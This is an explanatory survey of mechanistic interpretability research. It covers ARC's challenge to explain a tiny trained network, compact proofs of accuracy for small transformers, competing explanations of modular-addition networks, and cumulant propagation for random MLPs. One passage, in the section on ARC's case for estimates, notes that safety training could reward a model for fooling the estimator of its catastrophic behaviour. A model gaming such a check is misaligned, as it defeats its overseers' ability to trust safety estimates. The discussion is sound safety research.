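Two readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that each one's input from the other neurons is close to a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (or zero, if the second-largest is negative). The weights depend on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the data, though only about 95% for some subsets.

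ARC's formulas for neurons 1, 6 and 7 fit the same pattern. Neuron 6, for example, normally receives the largest number so far, but receives the second-largest if the largest has only just appeared. The reader's formula therefore supports ARC's account and extends it to neuron 8. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

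Martin Keane investigated that last question further. When Keane set every input number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so the neurons that ARC had not explained are not redundant.

In Keane's account, the network records position by rotation. The hidden state's 16 activations can be treated as a point in 16-dimensional space. As the network reads the list, this point moves along a spiral that lies mostly in a few of those dimensions, somewhat like a clock hand that starts to turn when a large number arrives. The angle at the end of the list shows how long ago the number arrived, and the output weights convert that angle into scores for the ten positions.

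The network also has to tell which of the two largest numbers is larger. Suppose they are in the third and seventh positions. If the largest is in the third position, the right answer is the seventh, and if it is in the seventh, the right answer is the third. Keane found that the main spiral has the same shape in both orders, and that a smaller offset, about a quarter of its size, distinguishes them. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the offset lowers the score of the earlier position and raises that of the later one. When it comes after, the offset does the reverse. The offset is approximately f(m) − f(s), where f is a function of position, m is the position of the largest number and s is the position of the second-largest.

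This account came mostly from observing the activations. ARC asked Keane in the comments whether the argument could be turned into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC said Keane would need to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, but seemed to be getting close.

Keane next looked at which neurons are on at each step. After a large number arrives, the neurons switch on and off in a fairly stable sequence. This makes the network much easier to analyse, because once the active neurons are known, each step is only a multiplication by a fixed grid of numbers, and several steps can be combined into a single grid. Keane needed a different grid for each pair of positions that the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy. There are 90 such pairs, compared with up to about 4 × 10³¹ combinations of active neurons.

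The grids confirmed that the two orders involve quite different calculations. When the second-largest number comes first, a single pattern of scores across the ten positions accounts for 87–93% of the variance in the scores. When the largest comes first, it takes three patterns to account for 94–98%. The grids also magnify the hidden state more when the second-largest comes first. Their largest eigenvalue (the factor by which a grid stretches its dominant direction) is then 1.37 to 2.91, compared with 0.76 to 1.05 when the largest comes first.

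Keane was unsure whether this was what ARC had asked for, and it does not include an estimate of the network's accuracy. It mainly leaves out the effect of the other eight numbers. Treating them as zero would give an estimate of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. About 20 random runs of the network would typically give an equally good estimate. To do better, Keane would have to work out from the weights how often the other numbers change the answer by changing which neurons are on or shifting the scores. This is similar to the problem of approximation error that ARC left open, which Keane's simplification makes easier to state but does not solve.

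### Whether anyone has met the challenge

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly met the challenge, whether by hand or with AI agents. This is only weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because ARC's post mentions no prize and the two readers took it up for fun. Keane started with no knowledge of the network and reached a fairly detailed account of how it represents position, which suggests that more people could learn much more about it. Whether they could use that knowledge to produce an estimate that competes with sampling is less clear, since ARC's researchers had worked on this family of networks for longer and had not managed it.

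ARC's later contest, run with the company AIcrowd and offering at least $100,000 in prizes, is about networks with random weights. In announcing it, ARC wrote that good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models", and that it hopes to begin with random networks and then work out how to adapt the methods at each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* also lists trained networks as a key open problem. If estimators for trained networks do need the history of training, as that paper predicts, people who try to explain the 432-parameter network from its final weights alone may lack information they need.

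## Small transformers whose accuracy was proved from an explanation

ARC wants estimates of a network's accuracy that are close to the truth. In a project that ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead sought proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Their paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), introduced the method, known as compact proofs, on transformers with 8,320 parameters, about 19 times as many as the network that ARC has not managed to explain.

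These transformers read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and no layers of ordinary neurons, and represents every number by 32 activations. It has 2,048 weights that turn numbers into activations, 128 that encode positions, 4,096 in the attention layer, and 2,048 that turn the result into scores for the 64 possible answers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. The networks' average accuracy on all 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible lists is 99.92%.

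### How the networks find the largest number

The network gives its answer at the last position in the list. The attention part sets how much each of the four numbers counts at that position, and the output part turns each number into scores for the possible answers. The last number also has a small effect on the scores without going through attention. Gross and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights together to reduce each part to a table that people can inspect.

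The attention table has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. In every row, the attention score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. In the list (10, 38, 40, 12), 40 gets almost 12 times as much as 38 and about 92% of the total.

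The output table shows that the network copies what it attends to. For input numbers above about 6, each row's highest score belongs to the input number itself. The exceptions matter only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. Position hardly matters, since average accuracy was 99.93% when Gross and colleagues removed its effect on attention.

### From an explanation to a shorter proof

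A proof in this framework has two parts: a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy.

Running the network on every list proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, and running the network on half the lists can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. None of these proofs requires understanding the network, so the test of an explanation is whether it allows a better bound for the same amount of work.

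To see how it can, suppose the right answer is 40 and consider a wrong answer such as 38. The lead of 38 over 40 in the final scores is a weighted average:

(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + w₄g₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

Here wᵢ is the attention weight on the i-th number, and gᵢ is how much that number raises the score of 38 relative to that of 40, including the small direct effect of the last number. The weights are positive, so the network scores 40 above 38 whenever the numerator is negative. If we ignore position and keep the last number fixed, each term in the numerator depends on only one number in the list.

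In the list (10, 25, 40, 12), either 10 or 25 has the larger term, and replacing the other number with that one can only raise the sum. So if the network is right on both (10, 10, 40, 12) and (25, 25, 40, 12), it is also right on the original list. The same reasoning reduces every list to lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of these three. The proof allows for position by assuming the least favourable order.

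This "cubic" proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average and takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the network on every list. It loses a few percentage points because it counts a list as wrong if any of its replacements fails, even when the network gets the list right. Jason Gross told Daniel Filan (2025), in episode *40* of the podcast AXRP, that the proof requires only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, with everything else treated as error.

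The saving in computation grows quickly with longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every possible list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

### Bounding the attention and output parts

Still shorter proofs have to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers, which requires more of the explanation.

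For the attention part, Gross and colleagues used the fact that the rows of the table are nearly identical, so a single rising sequence of 64 values captures most of what its 4,096 entries do. This pattern's singular value, a measure of its strength, is about 620 times the next largest. They kept this pattern in the proof and calculated a limit on how far the rest of the table could shift attention from one number to another.

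The attention pattern also simplifies the output part. If the largest number is 40, then 35 gets only about 1/480 as much attention. The proof can therefore group all numbers far enough below the largest and assume that each has the most harmful effect of any in the group. This lowers the proven accuracy only slightly, because these numbers get so little attention. But the proof counts every list where the runner-up is too close to the largest number as wrong.

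Bounding the parts separately creates another loss. Suppose one part contributes y to the right answer's lead and another contributes −y plus something small, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their separate worst cases are 0 and about −10, which add up to about −10. But these cases require different values of y, and the true sum is always close to zero. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by calculating the second part's average for each value of y and moving that average into the first part before looking for the worst cases. This raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2%, in about the same number of operations.

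They could not shorten the output part of the proof much further. The network passes 64 different numbers through only 32 activations and still copies nearly all of them correctly. Without a detailed account of how it does this, even the shortest proofs require multiplying out the output weights in full.

### What the length and the bound measure

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network: running every list, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter ones. These are some of the average results:

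| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Reduce lists to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last three proofs are about equally long here, but their lengths would grow at different rates in larger networks.

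In the table, using more of the explanation seems to make the bound worse, because the shorter proofs simplify the network more and each simplification loses something. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bound is tighter for networks that fit the explanation better, meaning their attention table is closer to a single pattern. In one type of proof, this closeness accounts for 41% of the variation between networks.

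*Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works, whatever method produced it. The length of the proof measures the explanation's simplicity, and the tightness of the bound measures its accuracy. But the grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The averaging remedy doubled the proved accuracy without changing the networks or the explanation, so a weak bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor.

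### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. After they subtract the main pattern from the attention weights, the remainder looks almost random. Removing it doesn't appear to harm the network, and Gross told Filan that doing so probably improves performance. Researchers doing an ordinary ablation would stop there, but for a proof they have to assume that the remainder takes the worst values it could have.

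The attention table is the product of four grids of weights, and each leaves a remainder. Suppose each remainder were a 32 by 32 grid of random entries, each 1 or −1. Each entry in the product of two remainders is a sum of 32 terms. These mostly cancel, so a typical sum is about 6 in size, but the worst case is 32. When all four are multiplied together, a typical entry is about 180 in size and the worst case is 32,768. Someone who knows only the size of the remainders' entries can't rule out the worst case without doing the multiplication, which is the work a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

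Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) give figures for a real matrix product of this kind. The largest difference between two entries in the same row is about 1.8, but a bound calculated one matrix at a time is 97, more than 50 times as large. When Gross and colleagues combined the errors this way, the resulting guarantee was trivial.

The weights of a network this small are easy to multiply out. But larger networks have ReLUs or similar functions between the grids of weights, and checking every combination of active neurons is about as much work as running every input. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up. Gross was more hopeful in the interview with Filan, and had not yet seen a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. One idea is to train networks further to shrink the noise. Another is to rearrange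 parts that overlap at random so that they overlap systematically, which would make the overlap easier to bound.

### Attempts on larger networks

Since 2024, researchers have extended compact proofs to networks that learn modular addition and other group operations. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) proves a different kind of property for a one-layer transformer that also has ordinary neurons. Its algorithm can prove that a given opening text "overwhelms" the network, meaning that the output stays the same whatever comes next, up to a chosen length. The proof relies on limiting how much the added text can influence the network in the worst case.

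*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the problem that someone has to write each compact proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activations in all layers of the first with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proposed proof starts from how well the original network would perform if this description were exact, then bounds the effect of the description's errors. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, its error is at most K times the previous layer's error, plus whatever error the layer itself adds. If K were 3 in every layer, an early error could grow 81-fold over four layers.

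On a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of neurons but guarantees nothing about the whole model. Part of the error comes from neurons that respond to several features at once. On average, a neuron's strongest feature supplied only 30% of its total input. The researchers raised this to 60% by penalising this mixing when they trained the crosscoder, with almost no loss of accuracy in its description.

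Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs to check interpretable stand-ins for single layers of language models. They bounded how far a stand-in could differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, these bounds were larger in later layers. Searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the large bounds were not just a weakness of the proof method. Retraining one stand-in cut its proven maximum error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after synonym replacements. This may be partly due to the model itself, whose next-word prediction changes in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym. The proofs treat each layer separately and do not yet scale to a whole model.

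### ARC's case for estimates

ARC concluded in 2024 that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. Its main reason is the problem of noise, which is that a proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they try to prove that something has no structure. For example, each digit should make up a tenth of the digits of π if they behave like random ones, but ARC noted that a proof was considered out of reach. ARC would rather assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and revise the estimate if more is found.

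Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, tried this on a similar transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) describes a method that follows the network's calculation step by step. For each quantity, it tracks ten values that represent the spread of possible results, and it treats quantities as independent where their exact relationship would take too much computation to work out. It estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. The cubic proof guarantees only 91.4% accuracy on average for lists of ten. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wu measured probability rather than accuracy and used only lists without repeated numbers, but the difference is large.

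Wu's estimates were less accurate when the network was less reliable. After Wu added random noise to the weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Overestimates are the more dangerous kind of error when judging safety, and a valid proof can't produce them. Wu also suspected that the estimate relies on too many assumptions to count as full understanding under surprise accounting.

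A guarantee can be too loose to be useful. The four-number networks get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong on average, but the cubic proof allows for nearly 800,000 failures. Testing on 10,000 random lists would give a much better estimate of overall accuracy. A proof is more useful when failures are rare or someone chooses the inputs maliciously, because it covers every list and can give more weight to the cases that matter most.

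The choice matters even more if developers train networks against the result. ARC hopes to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. Such training could reward a model for making the estimate wrong as well as for being safe, so ARC's plan requires an estimator that stays accurate during the training. Gross gave Filan a similar reason for using proofs to grade explanations written by AI systems: a system under strong pressure to score well can't get a better bound by cheating. Gross prefers to combine the approaches, using proofs for the parts of a network with clear structure and estimates for the noise.

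## Networks that learned modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made the field's best-known claim of full understanding in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers to do modular addition and said they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm these networks learned. The claim concerns a network 27 times the size of the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Later papers kept the outline of their explanation but revised its central step.

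Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12: seven hours after eight o'clock, it is three. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of them. The sizes they give for its parts add up to about 227,000 parameters:

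| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Turning each symbol into 128 activations | 14,592 |
| Encoding the three positions | 384 |
| Attention layer | 65,536 |
| Layer of 512 neurons | 131,712 |
| Turning the result into scores | 14,464 |
| Total | 226,688 |

### Adding by rotation

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. If the two numbers have angles A and B, the coordinates of their sum follow from two identities:

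cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On a clock with 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The angle-addition identities give the sum of the two angles a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. That point is at 90°, the position of 3.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1, because its angle is the same as A + B. On the clock, where the right answer is 3, 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

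With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore uses several circles. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart. The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds up the scores. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5, its neighbours about −2, and the highest-scoring other answers, 16 places away, about 2.6.

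### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues looked for this algorithm with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies. A list of 113 values can contain 56 frequencies, but the weights that encode the numbers make significant use of only six, and the rest of the network uses five of those. The map from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores has almost 58,000 entries. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55%. Combining the neurons' activations according to each pattern gives approximately the cosine or sine of A + B, which explains 93–98% of the variance in the result.

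Ablations supported the same account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores substantially increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the neurons with formulas that each use a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3% and did not affect accuracy. Such formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well.

The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy during training. These networks soon get all their training pairs right but do badly on other pairs until about 10,000 rounds of training, when accuracy on those other pairs rises sharply to nearly 100%. To see what happens before the jump, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

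For the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 it came to rely on them, but its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in the controlled setting of grokking. But Nanda and colleagues needed to know the finished network's five frequencies before they could compute the measures, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

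### A second algorithm

The identities require multiplying cosines and sines. ReLU neurons can't multiply two inputs directly, but an attention layer can, because it multiplies activations by attention weights that also depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 with every attention weight fixed at the same value. They found a different algorithm, which they named Pizza, and called the original one Clock.

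The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which requires only addition. These three pairs all add up to 3 on a 12-hour clock:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 240°, 210° | 225° | 0.97 |
| 9 and 6 | 270°, 180° | 225° | 0.71 |
| 11 and 4 | 330°, 120° | 45° | 0.26 |

Doubling either 45° or 225° gives 90°, the position of 3, so all midpoints for the same answer lie on one line through the centre, like the middle of two opposite pizza slices. A network can double an angle t using the approximation cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|. ReLU neurons can compute this easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

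The method fails when the two numbers are opposite on the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers are 6 and 8. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but the algorithm gives weak scores to pairs that nearly are. The networks with fixed attention had this weakness. For one circle in such a network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. That circle alone gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, so the network needs several circles that fail on different pairs.

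Zhong and colleagues could switch networks between the two algorithms, judged by their own measures, by changing how much attention depended on the input or how wide the network was. Many networks fit neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

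### Rival explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining any two members of a set into a third so that every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, whose members combine by doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two members' grids gives the grid for their combination. In their account, a network looks up the grids for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the grid for each possible answer. For modular addition the grids are rotations, so Clock is a special case of this algorithm. On the task of combining rearrangements, scores predicted from two sets of grids explained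 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies grids, except in a trivial case where each grid is a single number, 1 or −1. They argued that the network instead sorts rearrangements into cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 5. A neuron adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. The 25 combinations of object and place are together enough to identify any rearrangement.

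Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits this account too. Two rearrangements that share many cosets also tend to score highly when their grids are compared, so either algorithm would produce similar scores. To distinguish the accounts, Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative sums count as positive. If only the difference between zero and nonzero matters, a neuron should work at least as well after this change. The loss fell, which the grid account does not predict.

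Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned the competing explanations into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks trained on the task. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy. They could not get a useful bound from the grid explanation either, because it doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply grids. Their own explanation combines the two and adds that each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a small symmetrical set, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The rearrangements only shuffle the points within this set.

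This explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% across the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The guarantees were near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 55 networks fitted the explanation, and their average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only "roughly half" of the networks, and they discovered the gap in their understanding because the proofs failed.

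A weak guarantee from a compact proof does not refute the explanation the proof is based on. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction as the originals. So although those experiments could have counted against the coset explanation, passing them was weak evidence for it.

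### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, Pizza and coset accounts describe versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which the remainders of a whole number from 0 to 90 on division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. For example, a remainder of 3 on division by 7 narrows the number to one coset, a remainder of 10 on division by 13 narrows it to another, and only 10 is in both.

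Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. Numbers 8 apart are side by side on the circle with frequency 14, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. On the circle with frequency 35, they are almost opposite. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle narrows down the answer, and neurons that respond to parts of other circles rule out most of the remaining candidates.

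McCracken and colleagues proved that a few circles are enough. For addition modulo n, suppose the right answer should beat every rival by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with a probability of at least ρ. It is enough to choose m frequencies at random, where

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, seven frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the lead is more than a quarter. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n, and the number in the trained networks also grew logarithmically.

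McCracken and colleagues also corrected a detail of the 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues, which described the neurons with formulas that include products of waves. They found that a first-layer neuron's input, before ReLU, is close to a sum of one wave in the first number and one in the second. In networks of up to four layers without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with such sums and keep 100% accuracy.

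Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined whether Clock and Pizza really differ. They took a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the inputs to its neurons for one frequency. The points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do, instead of lying on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and the paper concludes that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". These experiments used only addition modulo 59, but they cast doubt on the best-known part of the original explanation, that attention multiplies cosines and sines.

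This revision has not become the standard view. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still cites Clock and Pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still asks how a trained network uses its waves to compute the sum precisely, and offers an answer for two-layer networks. McCracken and colleagues themselves don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why networks switch from using every frequency to using a few when they gain an extra layer or learn their own encoding of the numbers. They allow that the networks may be learning something that they and all earlier researchers have missed.

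### How 227,000 parameters can be compatible with 32

Nanda and colleagues' 2023 claim to have reverse engineered the algorithm and ARC's 2026 limit of 32 parameters use different standards. Nanda and colleagues showed that waves at five frequencies explain 95% of the variance in the scores, and that the network works as well or better when only those waves remain. ARC wants to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights, which requires showing from the weights that the other 5% rarely outweighs the right answer's lead. Nanda and colleagues showed that the 5% is harmless by removing it and measuring the loss over many inputs, which is good evidence but not a deduction from the weights.

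ARC has not graded the modular addition network by its own standards. It mentions modular addition and group operations as earlier work aimed at full understanding, and says only that the field is not close to fully understanding ARC's own networks, in its sense of the term. ARC's task is also harder because its networks take lists of ten real numbers, which nobody can test exhaustively, whereas running all 12,769 input pairs gives the exact accuracy of a modular addition network.

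Some later work meets a stricter standard than the 2023 paper. *Modular addition without black-boxes* proves bounds on the layer of neurons by treating the ReLUs as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with a sum over many points. This result and Wu and colleagues' guarantees are the closest the field has come to proving these explanations from the weights. But the result covers one part of the network, and the guarantees cover about half of the networks trained on rearrangements.

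The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. The modular addition network has 512 neurons for five frequencies, or about 100 for each. ARC's 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, while ARC's hand-built solution to the same task uses 22. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons fit a single wave better in wider networks, so extra neurons probably make this kind of network easier to explain. Long training with weight decay also helps, by removing leftovers of memorisation. A network with a few hundred parameters and no spare neurons may have to use each neuron for several jobs at once.

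### How much known mathematics helped

Stander and colleagues say such projects have succeeded largely because the tasks had a known structure, which researchers then found in the network. They list among their own advantages a small network, access to every possible input, and a well-studied branch of mathematics with tools for analysing it. They still found the work difficult, and the result surprised them.

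In networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, whether researchers can see a pattern depends on the mathematical tools they use. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers applied the ordinary Fourier transform to such networks and found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. The paper instead uses waves suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. If a network arranges numbers by their exponents, multiplication becomes addition around a clock, a pattern that is hard to see when the numbers are kept in their usual order.

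Known mathematics can also mislead researchers. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm is elegant and would solve the task, so it was a natural interpretation of the evidence, but the evidence also fit other accounts. A network also may not use the mathematics that seems to suit its task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, uses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate clock for each.

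For most of what language models do, researchers have no candidate algorithm to look for. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that explaining a network that does a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for the task by hand. They propose comparing two networks' internal activations to test whether the networks use the same algorithm, without first knowing what it is. If a large network matched a small one, researchers could study the small one instead, though they would still have to explain it.

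Knowing an algorithm for the task is not enough either, since ARC's hand-built network did not explain its trained one with 432 parameters. Researchers studying modular addition could also describe the weights as waves, which left nearly all the entries close to zero and the rest few enough to read. Nobody has found a description that similarly simplifies the 11 neurons that ARC left unexplained.

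## Predicting what random networks do without running them

Good estimates are hard to produce even for a trained network of 432 parameters, so ARC has turned to untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a method for random networks, since every network is random before training, and the inductive step is to adapt the method as training proceeds. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder and has finished only part of the base case.

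ARC's researchers expect the disorder of a random network to remain after training, with useful structure added to it. A method that handled this disorder could also help with the kind of noise that weakened the compact proofs. If no good algorithm exists even for random networks, ARC would rather find out early and give up the project.

### The problem

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC, May 2026) is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of ordinary layers of neurons, one after another. Each layer has n neurons (the width), and there are L hidden layers (the depth) between the input and the output. Every weight is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a standard starting point for training because it keeps activations at about the same size from layer to layer.

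The inputs are n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. An algorithm receives one network's weights and has to estimate the average of each output over all inputs. This average differs between networks, although averaging over all possible weights as well would give zero, because each output weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Most theory about random networks fixes the input instead of the weights and describes what happens across many networks.

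### One neuron

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of activations through the network instead of following individual inputs. ARC introduced it in 2022, but other researchers had already used simpler versions.

Suppose two first-layer neurons compute A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂) from separate inputs x₁ and x₂. A second-layer neuron receives z = 2A − B, and we want the average of ReLU(z).

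A and B are each zero half the time and otherwise follow the positive half of a bell curve. Each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The mean of z is 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40, and its variance is 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. Adding the variances this way works only because A and B are independent. If they were always equal, z would equal A and have a variance of 0.34. The method therefore has to track covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together.

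ReLU is harder to handle than a weighted sum, because the average of ReLU(z) depends on the whole shape of z's distribution. If z followed a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the answer would be

average of ReLU(z) = μ × (probability that z is positive) + σ² × (height of the curve at zero)

which gives 0.40 × 0.62 + 1.70 × 0.29 = 0.74. The true average is 0.65, so this estimate is 15% too high.

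The estimate is off because z does not follow a bell curve. For one thing, its distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail on the right. The third cumulant measures this. For a single quantity, it is the average cubed distance from the mean, and it is zero for a bell curve. It is 0.33 for A and 2³ × 0.33 − 0.33 = 2.3 for z. The simplest correction for a third cumulant κ₃ is to subtract

κ₃ × μ × (height of the curve at zero) / 6σ²

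which is about 0.03 here and brings the estimate down to 0.72. Higher cumulants describe finer departures from a bell curve, and further corrections can use them.

The corrections work slowly in this example because z has only two inputs. The method suits wide networks because a sum of many independent terms is much closer to a bell curve. The bell-curve estimate is 17% too high with weights of 1 and −1 on A and B, but only about 0.04% too high with 256 such neurons, half weighted w and half −w.

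### The whole network

To apply this to a full network, ARC's algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. With K = 1 it tracks means, K = 2 adds the covariance of every pair of neurons, and K = 3 adds a third cumulant for every triple. It starts from the inputs, which have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants. It calculates exactly how each layer of weights changes the cumulants. It approximates each ReLU with a limited number of terms from a sum of polynomials suited to the bell curve, then calculates the new cumulants from those terms. Its final estimate is the mean of each output after the last layer.

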